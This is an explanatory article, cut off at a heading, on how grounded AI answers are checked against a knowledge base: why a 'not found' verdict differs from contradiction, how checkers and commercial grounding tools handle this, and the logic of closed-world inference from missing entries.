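# Treating absence from a knowledge base as a warning sign in grounded AI answers

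## How a grounded answer is checked against its reference

A grounded answer is a reply that an AI system should base on a given reference, such as a university's records, a hospital's guidelines or an encyclopedia. Because the reference is fixed, a person or a second program can split the answer into statements, look up each one and flag any that the reference doesn't contain. These flags are easy to produce, but it is also easy to read too much into them. The system may have made the statement up, but the search may also have been poor, or nobody may have recorded the fact.

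### Language models, grounding and retrieval

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in the very large body of writing it was trained on. Chatbots and AI assistants run on such models. The user's question serves as the start of a text, which the model continues with an answer.

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay fixed once training ends. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that this knowledge can be incomplete, incorrect or out of date, and that it does not include a client's files or yesterday's news. They add that a model lacking the knowledge often invents an answer, and that even when it answers correctly, it cannot point to the passage that supports it.

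The common remedy is grounding, in which developers give the model a reference and instruct it to answer from that. A ten-page handbook fits in the model's input, but a large collection does not, and models make poor use of very long inputs, so the system has to select what to include, a step called retrieval. Before any question arrives, a program cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, a search component called the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it, and the system places the top few in the model's input with the question. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some retrievers match words and miss passages that make the same point in different words. Others compare numerical representations of meaning, and many systems use both methods. Cutting documents at a fixed length can also split a fact between two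 passages.

Grounding does not confine the model to the passages. The model still has what it learned in training, and an answer can mix the two sources without showing which claims came from which, so the answer is checked against the reference.

### The check, step by step

Suppose a university runs an assistant that answers questions from the university's records. A student asks about a lecturer, and the assistant replies, "Dr Lund teaches Statistics 201 this spring, won the 2023 teaching prize, and has her office in room 4.12."

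The sentence contains three claims, and each can be right or wrong independently of the others. The checker therefore splits the sentence and rewrites each part so that it can be understood alone. The last part becomes "Dr Lund's office is in room 4.12". Next, the checker searches the timetable, the list of prizes and the room directory for entries relevant to each claim. Finally, it compares each claim with the entries it found and returns a verdict.

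Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, followed the same order on a large scale. They had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked samples of them, first against Wikipedia. The check is the same as for grounded answers, although these models had no reference to work from. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article. Each claim had to name its subject, make a single statement and contain no opinion or hedging. A program then fetched the Wikipedia article, searching only by the subject's name so that the wording of the generated text could not affect which evidence was chosen. The checking model compared each claim with that evidence and labelled it "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". A human annotator reviewed a sample of these verdicts and agreed with roughly nine in ten of those labelled "supported" or "insufficient".

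### Supported, contradicted, not found

A reference R supports a claim c if it entails c (R ⊨ c), meaning that c must be true if R is true. It contradicts c if it entails the denial of c (R ⊨ ¬c). If the checker can establish neither, the verdict is "not found". Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) use this notation in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* and stress that failing to entail c is strictly weaker than entailing ¬c. For example, a page that never mentions Dr Lund neither supports nor contradicts any claim about her.

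Contradicted claims must be distinguished carefully from claims that are not found. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early large dataset that uses the three-way scheme. Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia, then labelled them "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". The researchers advised labelling the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" when the evidence only describes her as a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships. For "refuted", they wanted more explicit evidence, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship. Similarly, a timetable entry that lists a Dr Berg as teacher of Statistics 201 does not contradict a claim that someone else teaches it if two lecturers can share the course.

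*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) treats "not found" as a property of a claim together with the evidence it is compared with, so different evidence can change the verdict without changing whether the claim is true. Automatic checkers do not always learn this. Qiu and colleagues trained one on examples in which "not enough information" always came with an empty placeholder instead of evidence. It scored perfectly on further placeholders. When it was given 54 claims with evidence that was on topic but did not settle them, it recognised none as unsettled and labelled most of them "supported".

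Many systems report fewer than three verdicts. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that breaks an answer into triples (two things and the relation between them), tests each against the supplied text, and marks the whole answer inconsistent if any triple fails. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts answers with at least one claim that the retrieved text does not support, whether the text contradicts the claim or does not address it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial tool that returns a score from 0 to 1, which loosely approximates the share of an answer's claims that the supplied facts support. A score of 0.7 does not show whether the remaining claims contradict those facts or merely go beyond them. Amazon Web Services' *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* distinguishes more categories, including "valid", "invalid"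 and "satisfiable", a term from logic for a claim that could be true without conflict.

Saeed and Razniewski's results show how much information is lost when contradicted and unverified claims get the same verdict. In articles by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did not settle the other 30.5%. A two-way check would have grouped the last two categories together as unsupported. That group would have held nearly a third of the claims, and Wikipedia contradicted only about one in 26 of them.

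*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) reserves "hallucination", the usual word for a model's fabrications, for claims that are false according to the chosen reference. A claim that nobody can evaluate should be labelled "unknown" or "ambiguous" instead. Whether flagging such a claim is a mistake depends on whether the checker tests for faithfulness (the answer contains only what the reference supports) or factual correctness (the answer contains only what is true).

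### Where a fact can be missing

A search can fail to find support for a claim because the claim is false, but also because the retriever didn't return the relevant passage or the knowledge base doesn't contain the fact. In the last two cases, the claim may still be true.

The passages a checker reads are a small fraction of the knowledge base. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that reads at most eight passages per claim. In one condition, these are drawn from about twenty million Wikipedia passages. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a made-up claim, that the founder of Acme was born in France. Confirming it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The passage about Alder shares only the content word "France" with the claim, so a single search may well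 miss it. If it does, the system reports the claim as not found even though the knowledge base entails it.

*MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares two queries for which the document collection held the right guidance. The retriever returned that guidance for one query. For the other, it returned the definition section of the same source and a study exercise, and the answer was vague.

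Sometimes the fact is nowhere in the collection, and better search cannot help. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) covers questions that require several linked facts. In 27.3% of the steps, the system had retrieved the passage that was supposed to contain the needed fact, but the fact was not there. The researchers then checked every passage in the collection that contained the answer's wording, which often appeared elsewhere, and found none that stated the relation the step required. But when the retriever had missed the right passage, re-ranking the search results raised accuracy by 25.3%.

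Most checks, even those done by people, don't allow enough effort to tell these two situations apart. Thorne and colleagues reserved "not enough info" for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle. But their annotators worked only from the introductory sections of articles and were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

A checker can also return "not found" when its input contains the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues also ran their claims against small collections, where the evidence was easy to find. Their system wrongly labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence, and for 33 of these the judging model had the complete evidence in its input. The model abstained in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18 it gave a verdict, but automatic rules overturned it. These rules accept a verdict only if the rest of the model's reply supports it.

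The checker sees only the retrieved passages, so treating a missing entry as evidence that a claim is false requires two assumptions: that the search would have found an entry if there were one, and that the knowledge base would have an entry if the fact were real. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) show why these assumptions matter in *When Absence Is Evidence*. Someone asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and has a list of titles without that phrase. The same list can support different answers depending on where it came from. If it is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it holds the top twenty results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown. The answer is also unknown if the list is a complete index of the main track alone, because the question was about all tracks.

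Absence from a source can support a denial if the source is complete, but should leave the matter open if it is not. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether language models respect this distinction. It likewise keeps the facts fixed and varies only what the model is told about the completeness of its source. Some databases settle what absence means by adopting the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever does not follow from the records is false.

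### Dr Lund's missing entries

Now suppose the checker finds none of the three claims about Dr Lund. The timetable doesn't list her for Statistics 201, her name is not on the list of prizes, and the room directory has no entry for her. How worried the student should be depends on how the university keeps each record.

By rule, every course taught has an entry in the timetable, so if the search worked, the claim about Statistics 201 is practically refuted. A student who had planned a semester around it should change the plan.

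Staff enter prizes only when someone remembers, so the list probably lacks many winners, and the absence of Dr Lund's name is only weak evidence that Dr Lund didn't win. The sensible reaction is to treat the prize as unconfirmed and, if it matters, to ask the people who award it.

To check the room, the student first needs to know whether Dr Lund arrived after the directory was last updated. Staff update it once a year. If they last did so in September and she arrived in January, the directory could not contain her office, even if the assistant's answer is correct. If she has worked in the building for five years, the missing entry is odd and the claim deserves a second look.

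The checker gives the same output for the course, the prize and the room. When is "not found" a good reason for suspicion?

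## Two meanings of an "unsupported" flag

Suppose the university's assistant shows a flag beside the claim that Dr Lund won the 2023 teaching prize. One student takes the flag to mean that the assistant went beyond the university's records, against its instructions. Another takes it to mean that Dr Lund probably didn't win. Both readings are sensible, but they need different evidence. If the records don't contain the prize, the assistant broke its instructions, even if Dr Lund did win. But the missing entry is only a clue about whether Dr Lund won.

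If Dr Lund did win and the staff forgot to record it, the flag was correct as a judgement of faithfulness but a false alarm about factual correctness.

### When each reading fits

A tenant asks an assistant to summarise a lease, and the summary includes the sentence "The landlord must give 24 hours' notice before entering." Local law requires this notice, but the lease doesn't mention it. The sentence is true, but it is still an error in the summary because people read each line of a summary as a report of what the document contains. A checker can find the error by comparing the summary with the whole lease, without looking up the law.

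Google Cloud illustrates the same point with an example in which a developer supplies the fact that Toronto is the capital of Ontario and names Wikipedia as its author. The claim that Wikipedia cites Toronto as the capital then counts as grounded. The claim that the Government of Ontario says so is less well grounded because the supplied text doesn't attribute the statement to the government, even though the government would surely agree with it.

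Someone who asks which city the River Yarra flows through wants a true answer but, unlike the tenant, seldom cares which document it came from. If the assistant replies "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" and its source mentions only Melbourne, the extra detail is true and does no harm. A false detail could mislead the person, so they may still want a warning when a detail has no support. But the warning helps only if false details lack support more often than true ones do.

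Some assistants' answers need to be checked both for support in the knowledge base and for correctness. A hospital may want its assistant to repeat only doses from the approved guideline, while the nurse needs the dose to be right. A correct dose from a foreign textbook would break the hospital's rule, and a dose copied from a misprint in the guideline would be wrong even though it followed the rule.

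Researchers have used "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. According to Liu and colleagues, the word first meant, in machine translation, a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers who worked on summaries then applied it to any passage that the document did not support, even a true one. As language models grew more capable, many writers began to use it for anything factually wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that is shown a text saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct.

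### The two criteria

Valjakka and colleagues write both tests as formulas. Let a be an answer and R the reference, and let 1 mean that the answer fails. The test for faithfulness is:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if R ⊭ c for at least one claim c in a; otherwise 0.

The test for factual correctness is:

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if, for at least one claim c in a, either R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false; otherwise 0.

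A specific claim gives a detail that someone could verify, such as a name, date or number. A vague answer such as "I am not sure" makes no specific claim, so it passes the correctness test even if it is unhelpful.

The River Yarra question comes from their study, where the whole reference is the word "Melbourne". The answer "Melbourne" passes both tests and "Sydney" fails both. "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" also fails both because the added detail is false, even though the city is right. One of the models in the study answered that the river flows through Melbourne, "the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". This answer fails the faithfulness test because the word "Melbourne" alone doesn't entail anything about state capitals, but it passes the correctness test because everything in it is true.

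If everything in R is true, then everything R entails is also true, so any incorrect answer is also unfaithful to R. A perfect faithfulness checker would therefore catch every error, and its only mistakes about correctness would be false alarms on true answers that R does not entail.

The guarantee no longer holds once the reference contains an error, because the checker then passes any false claim that the reference supports. The formula for correctness also counts every answer that contradicts the reference as wrong, even when the answer is right and the reference is mistaken.

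A checker can judge faithfulness from the answer and the reference alone. To judge whether a claim is correct when the reference does not settle it, the checker needs another source, such as a web search, a person or what the checking model learned in training.

### How much the choice of test changes the verdicts

Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect on 300 questions from three public collections: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question, producing 900 answers.

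A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. The annotator compared each answer with the short reference answer first, then checked Wikipedia or the wider web if that did not settle a claim. The annotator did not penalize true additions, and judged 499 answers correct and 401 to contain an error. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.808.

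Seven language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. Under the faithfulness prompt, each judge had to flag any claim that the reference answer did not support, without using outside knowledge. Under the correctness prompt, each judge had to treat absence from the reference as different from contradiction, and flag only contradictions and specific falsehoods. The table shows each judge's total errors over all 900 answers, measured against the human labels.

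| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: false alarms | Faithfulness prompt: missed errors | Correctness prompt: false alarms | Correctness prompt: missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

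OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed the most. On Llama-3-8B's answers, its false alarms fell from 110 to 20, while its missed errors rose from 1 to 13. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers.

When the reference is very short, a faithfulness flag can be a weak sign of error. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 778 of the 900 answers, and 51% of those contained an error, compared with 45% of all the answers. A flag therefore gave readers little more reason to doubt an answer. Under the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 430 answers, and 82% of those contained an error.

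Despite the improvement, every judge missed more errors under the correctness prompt. GPT-5.4 missed 47, compared with 4 under the faithfulness prompt. The faithfulness prompt could still be the better screen, even for finding falsehoods, if missed errors would do serious harm and someone has time to check hundreds of flags.

The change had little effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On the Llama answers, its false alarms fell from 27 to 17 and its missed errors rose from 16 to 18. Even when told to flag everything unsupported, it let most true additions pass. Valjakka and colleagues do not know why. This looks like good judgement if the aim is to find falsehoods, but a developer who wanted a strict check against the source might not have got one. The study can't settle this, because nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness.

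Llama-3-8B erred in the opposite direction as a judge, missing 260 of the 401 errors under the correctness prompt. Like all the other judges, it had passed a simple test of whether it could follow the instructions. A plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that checking whether an added detail is true requires factual knowledge, and a small model has less of it.

The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which might have explained the gain. To test this, the researchers wrote a short correctness prompt and a long, structured faithfulness prompt, and ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini. The short and long faithfulness prompts produced 266 and 317 false alarms, while the short and long correctness prompts produced 60 and 56. The gain came from the criterion rather than the prompt's length or structure, and one added sentence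 about absence was enough to convey that criterion.

### Entailment models and added details

Valjakka and colleagues included a checker that takes no written instructions, a model trained only to estimate whether one text entails another. They gave it the reference answer and the generated answer, and counted the generated answer as a hallucination when the estimated probability of entailment was below one half. The checker flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers and missed 6 of the 401 with errors. For each of the three answering models, over 98% of the checker's mistakes were false alarms, as expected from the logic of the two tests.

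Even with the threshold lowered to 0.01, the best setting and the lowest the researchers tried above zero, agreement with the human labels stayed modest. This kind of entailment score groups true additions with false ones, so no threshold separates them cleanly.

To find the cause of the false alarms, the researchers also took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model cut each one down to its core, using only deletions. People checked the results and discarded two bad cuts, leaving 138 pairs. The median length fell from 51 words to 12. GPT-5-mini then judged both versions under the faithfulness prompt and flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Shortening removed the flag in 45 pairs, including the River Yarra answer, and introduced one in 4.

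So added material caused many of the false alarms, though 28 answers were flagged in both versions. The added material included true facts, such as the capital of Victoria, and padding, such as the model's remark about being a helpful AI.

These rates are not reliable estimates for a university handbook or a hospital guideline. The references in the study were often only a few words long, so almost any full sentence went beyond them. A longer reference would support more of what an assistant adds. The answering models were small, the questions were in English, and a length limit cut off 258 of the answers. Judges also agreed less with the annotator as answers got longer. The direction of the error probably does carry over, since it follows from the definitions.

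A "false alarm" in these figures is an error only if the aim was to find falsehoods. Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the right target for grounded answers and summaries. They object to using faithfulness labels in tests meant to measure correctness.

### Two verdicts or three

A checker with two verdicts has to group claims it did not find in the reference with either the contradicted claims or the supported ones. If it groups them with contradicted claims, it tests faithfulness. The other grouping flags only contradictions, so the assistant can invent freely on any subject the reference does not cover. In both cases, the result no longer shows which claims were not found. A checker with three verdicts reports "not found" separately, so a hospital can treat it as a failure and a trivia site can let it pass.

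Valjakka and colleagues used an entailment model trained partly on FEVER, the 2018 dataset with three labels. But they reduced the model's output to one probability and one threshold, which removed the distinction between refuted and unsettled claims.

VeriScore, a 2024 method for scoring long answers, first sets aside statements that nobody could verify, such as advice and opinion, so that an answer doesn't lose points for them. It then checks the remaining claims against web search results and counts how many are supported. But a claim that the results contradict lowers the share of supported claims just as much as one they don't settle.

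A three-label scheme can still lack a label for "not found". *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts 17 datasets under a common scheme for comparing hallucination detectors. A language model labels each answer "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". "Abstention" means that the answering model declined to commit itself, and the benchmark excludes these answers from scoring. An answer that is true but goes beyond its source has no label of its own. Such an answer arguably deserves different treatment in trivia questions than in document summaries, and the datasets include both.

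In other tests of detectors, a similarity score obscures the choice. Valjakka and colleagues describe several studies that counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a short reference answer. One study set the cutoff at 0.3 on a common overlap measure, and others set it at 0.5. Doing well on such labels shows that a detector can predict resemblance to the reference, but not necessarily that it can find falsehoods. This matters more when developers use the detector's verdicts as training rewards, because a model then learns to avoid whatever the detector penalises.

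The argument for two verdicts is that the third is hard to assign reliably. A system can return "not found" even when it was given the evidence, as Pavlíček and colleagues saw, and a cautious checker can apply the label to difficult claims instead of deciding them. A third verdict may also have no practical use if the only possible response to a flag is to block the answer. But a two-way check can hide a few contradicted claims among many unsettled ones, as in Saeed and Razniewski's comparison with Wikipedia.

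### What commercial checks return

Google Cloud's grounding check treats each sentence as one claim and checks whether the supplied facts wholly entail it. It returns citations to the supporting passages for each supported sentence and an empty citation list for each unsupported one. The documented outputs don't include a separate verdict for contradiction.

In Google Cloud's tool, an empty citation list can mean that a sentence is partly wrong or that the supplied text doesn't cover its subject. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the text names Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars of *Titanic*. The sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation, although half of it is right. A sentence about the film's budget, which the text never mentions, would get no citation either. The tool marks sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Here is what I found", as needing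 no check.

Amazon offers two kinds of check, and they handle missing information differently. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a tool that gives each response a grounding score and blocks those that score below a threshold the developer sets. The tool treats any information that isn't in the source as ungrounded. In the documentation's example, the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan. The response "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score because it contradicts the source. "It is raining outside" also gets a low score, because the source doesn't mention the weather. A separate relevance score tells these two apart, but only because the weather has nothing to do with the question, so it would not help with an invented detail about Tokyo.

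The default version of this tool lowers the score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. A second version tolerates reasoning and scores paraphrases more consistently. The same response can therefore score differently in the two versions, and AWS tells developers to retest their thresholds when they switch.

Both companies describe these scores partly as measures of whether a response is true. Google Cloud presents its support score as a measure of "the overall accuracy of the response", and AWS writes that its tool detects low-scoring responses "as hallucinations". The tools actually measure something closer to faithfulness to the sources. A developer who relies on the companies' descriptions could block many correct answers, believing them to be false.

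Amazon's other tool, described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, checks answers against formal logical rules. The developer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the system turns it into rules about a fixed set of variables. Language models then translate each question and answer into those variables. A solver, a program that tests logical statements for consistency, checks the translation against the rules.

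Under one rule in the documentation, a full-time employee with more than 12 months' service is eligible for parental leave. If an employee writes that they work full time and have been there for 18 months, and the assistant replies that they are eligible, the solver returns "valid" because the rule and the stated facts imply the answer. If the employee mentions only that they work full time, the solver returns "satisfiable" for the same reply. The result includes one scenario in which the reply is true and one in which it is false, so the developer can see that the length of service is missing. AWS suggests asking the user for the missing fact, adding the condition to the answer, or sending the answer with a caveat. If the answer breaks a rule, the solver returns "invalid", and AWS advises withholding the answer.

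The solver applies the rule literally. If this were the only rule, the solver would also return "satisfiable" for an answer telling a part-time employee that they are eligible, because the rule does not exclude part-time staff. Many people would read the handbook's sentence as excluding them.

A claim can also fall outside the variables, in which case it never reaches the solver. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the result may still be "valid". The system lists the part it could not translate, but a program that reads only the main verdict would miss that list. AWS tells developers to treat untranslated content as a warning sign.

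| Check | The reference contradicts the claim | The reference does not settle the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, grounding check | No citation | No citation |
| AWS, contextual grounding | Low grounding score | Low grounding score |
| AWS, Automated Reasoning | "Invalid", with the rules that the claim breaks | "Satisfiable", or a notice that the system could not translate the claim |

### Stating the reference and the rule for conflicts

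Liu and colleagues propose that everyone who reports a hallucination rate should name the reference they measured it against, such as one document, a database or a dated copy of Wikipedia. Evaluators should also state which part of that reference the model could see when it answered, and give a rule for conflicts, such as "the retrieved documents override what the model remembers". Once these are fixed, each claim can be classified as true, false or unknown.

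Their example of a grounded answer concerns Freedonia, the invented country in a Marx Brothers film. The retrieved document explains that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that two million people live in the country. Under the rule that documents override memory, the two claims about Freedstadt are false. The population claim is unknown because the document gives no figure, so it does not count as a hallucination.

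Liu and colleagues defend a common definition against critics who say that summaries, general questions and web-browsing agents each have working methods of their own and do not need one. They argue that it is hard, without a shared definition, to explain why a model can improve on a test of faithful summaries and get worse on a test of factual accuracy. The two results do not conflict, because the tests use different references.

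The proposal leaves several choices to the evaluator, who has to split the answer into claims without turning "X is likely true" into "X is true". Where sources disagree, choosing which one prevails may be subjective. No complete reference exists for general questions, so Liu and colleagues recommend a limited one with a version number. The resulting score measures agreement with that reference, and it measures truth only as far as the reference is right.

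Liu and colleagues' definition also differs from the one used in older research on summaries, where every unsupported addition counted as a hallucination. Under the newer definition, the sentence about 24 hours' notice in the lease summary could be labeled unknown and not counted. An evaluator who wants to catch it has to add a rule about what the lease's omissions mean.

The framework allows such rules, and two of the paper's examples include one. For the summary of a news article, the evaluator declares the article a complete and authoritative account of the events. For an agent that operates a web page, the evaluator declares that the page's code lists every button. The agent reports that it will click a "Submit" button, but the code contains only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". Although no line of the code rules out a "Submit" button, the claim that one exists counts as false because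 the list is complete.

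## What logic permits one to infer from a missing entry

In the web page example, the "Submit" button counts as non-existent only because the evaluator declared the list of buttons complete. Computer scientists worked out the logic of this inference in the 1970s, when they began building databases that could answer questions by deduction. Later work builds on the account in Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977).

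Reiter's opening example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If he finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, he concludes that it does not. The database doesn't state this directly, so his conclusion also depends on the assumption that the airline records every connection.

### Who does not teach B?

Reiter isolates that assumption using a database with four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and one table.

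| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| a | A |
| a | B |
| b | B |
| c | C |

Ordinary logic can't establish from the table who does not teach B, although most people would answer c and d. Nothing in the four rows proves that c does not teach B. Someone would have to add that fact, along with a negative fact for each of the seven other pairs that don't occur. Reiter points out that negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so storing them all may be unworkable. A university with 500 lecturers and 2,000 courses has a million possible pairs, and only a few thousand of them are real.

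Under the open-world assumption, the database supports only what follows from its contents, and everything else stays unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever does not follow is false. Call a single positive statement such as "c teaches B" an atomic fact. The closed-world assumption then replaces the reference R with a larger one:

R_closed = R ∪ {¬A : A is an atomic fact and R ⊭ A}

This rule adds the denial of every atomic fact that R does not entail. For the teacher table, it adds eight denials, including "c does not teach B" and "d does not teach B", so the answer to the question becomes {c, d}. Reiter shows that a program can get this answer without anyone writing the denials down. It finds the teachers who teach B and subtracts them from the list of all teachers: {a, b, c, d} − {a, b} = {c, d}.

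The formula tests whether R entails a fact, not just whether R has a row for it. In Reiter's second database, the supplier table has no row for a company called Foobar, but the database also has a rule that Foobar supplies all widgets. Foobar therefore supplies each of the four widgets, and a program that checked only the rows would wrongly conclude that it doesn't. Similarly, a claim isn't missing from a handbook if it follows from two passages taken together.

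Reiter notes that leaving negative facts unstated "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not use the closed-world assumption, because the missing row would count as a denial. Reiter thought most applications met this condition. That is plausible for a flight schedule, since the airline decides which flights exist and is very unlikely to omit one from its own list. It is much less plausible for an encyclopedia or the university's list of prizes.

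### How the assumption can produce a contradiction

The closed-world assumption can go wrong even when the records have no gaps. Suppose a department's only notice about Statistics 201 reads "Dr Lund or Dr Berg will teach the course." The notice does not entail that Dr Lund will teach it, or that Dr Berg will, so the assumption adds the denial of each claim. R_closed then contains the notice and both denials, which together are contradictory, although the notice alone was consistent and perhaps true. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so R_closed would support any claim. Reiter gives the same case in symbols, as a database that contains only "Pa or Pb".

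Reiter proved that a large class of databases, the Horn databases, stay consistent, though he knew of no exact test for which databases do. They are named after the logician Alfred Horn. Written as a rule, a Horn statement has any number of conditions and at most one conclusion. "Whoever supplies a part also supplies its subparts" is a Horn statement. So are plain facts, which have no conditions, and prohibitions such as "nobody both teaches and takes the same course", which have no positive conclusion. "Anyone who teaches Statistics 201 is a professor or a lecturer" is not a Horn statement, because it has two alternative conclusions.

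By the theorem, a consistent Horn database remains consistent after the closed-world assumption adds its denials. Reiter leaves out the proof, but one can prove it by treating every atomic fact that the database entails as true and all others as false. Every rule then holds, because if the database entails the rule's conditions, it also entails the conclusion. Every prohibition holds as well, because a database that entailed the forbidden combination would have been inconsistent from the start. This argument fails for "or" statements, because a database can entail the whole statement without entailing either half.

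In 1982, Jack Minker proposed a generalised closed-world assumption for databases with such statements. It denies an atomic fact only if the fact is not a live alternative in any "or" statement that the database entails. An alternative is live if the database would no longer entail the statement with that alternative removed. Under this assumption, the department's notice leaves both Dr Lund and Dr Berg as possible teachers of the course, but we can still conclude that Dr Holm, whom the notice doesn't mention, will not teach it.

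Neither result guarantees that the added denials are true. The university's list of prizes contains only plain facts, so it is a Horn database, and adding "Dr Lund did not win" can never cause a contradiction. If she won and nobody recorded it, the denial is false even though it is consistent with the list.

### Negation as failure

A program usually establishes that a database does not entail a fact by searching for a proof and failing to find one. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described a query program that infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. He showed that every denial the program reaches follows from a "completed" version of the database, which spells out definitions that the original leaves implicit.

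*Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, explains how to build the completed version. If the rules for a fact a are "a if b₁", "a if b₂" and so on up to "a if bₙ", the completion combines them into one statement:

a ↔ b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

The completion makes the ways the rules give for *a* to be true the only ways. Under the completion, a fact with no rules is false. If the parental-leave rule in Amazon's documentation were the only rule, its completion would make part-time staff ineligible, whereas Amazon's solver leaves their eligibility open.

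Clark's condition that every possible proof must fail is hard to meet. Suppose a database's only rule is "p if p". A program that tries to prove p must first prove p, and so on without end, so the attempt never fails and the program reaches no conclusion. The completion, p ↔ p, does not settle whether p is true either. Under Reiter's definition, p would be false because the database does not entail it, but a search that never finishes cannot establish that p is not entailed. Similarly, a checker that reads only a few retrieved passages has not tried every possible proof, so its failure to find support does not justify a denial even if the collection is complete.

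### Conclusions that a new entry can overturn

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines ordinary deduction as monotonic because whatever follows from a set of statements still follows after someone adds more. Inference from absence is non-monotonic. Adding the row "c teaches B" to Reiter's table shrinks the answer to "Who does not teach B?" from {c, d} to {d}. The earlier answer was correctly reasoned, but it no longer follows.

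A conclusion can change several times as entries arrive. In an example from *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, an agent looking for holidays has no entry that a resort is on a beach, so it infers that the resort is not on one. It then learns that the resort is on a beach, and infers by default that guests can swim there. It withdraws that conclusion when it learns that the beach is in an enclosed bay near a big city, where the default is no swimming. When it learns that the resort is in British Columbia, which the rules treat as an exception, it again concludes that guests can swim.

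As long as entries are only added to the reference, a claim that an explicit entry contradicts stays contradicted, but a claim judged false because no entry supported it may gain support later. When storing a verdict of the second kind, it therefore makes sense to record which version of the reference was used, and to repeat the check when the reference changes.

### Why an open-world reference cannot answer "no"

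Never inferring anything from absence avoids these errors, but then a database of positive facts, with rules that have only positive conclusions, can never entail a denial. Its entries and rules would all hold in a world where every atomic fact is true, so that every teacher teaches every student and every flight goes everywhere. The database therefore cannot rule out any atomic fact. Under the open-world assumption, Reiter's airline could answer "yes" or "unknown" to a question about flight 103, but never "no".

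The remedy is to record some negative facts explicitly. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of the field, explains why open-world knowledge bases need them. References in ordinary prose can also contradict some claims because readers apply rules that the text doesn't state. In an example Saeed and Razniewski gave their checking model, the claim gives a founding year of 1850 and the evidence gives 1920. The dates conflict only because a thing has one founding year. No similar rule covers prizes, so a page that lists three prizes does not contradict a claim about a fourth.

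Saeed and Razniewski chose the open-world assumption. They instructed the model to answer "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention something. Without this rule, they write, a naive judge confuses the two and inflates the rate of false claims. But if a model invents a prize, Wikipedia will rarely contain anything incompatible with it, so the claim will usually be labeled "insufficient". The small share of claims that Wikipedia contradicted therefore gives little idea of how many of the "insufficient" ones were invented.

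### Calling a claim false and calling it suspect

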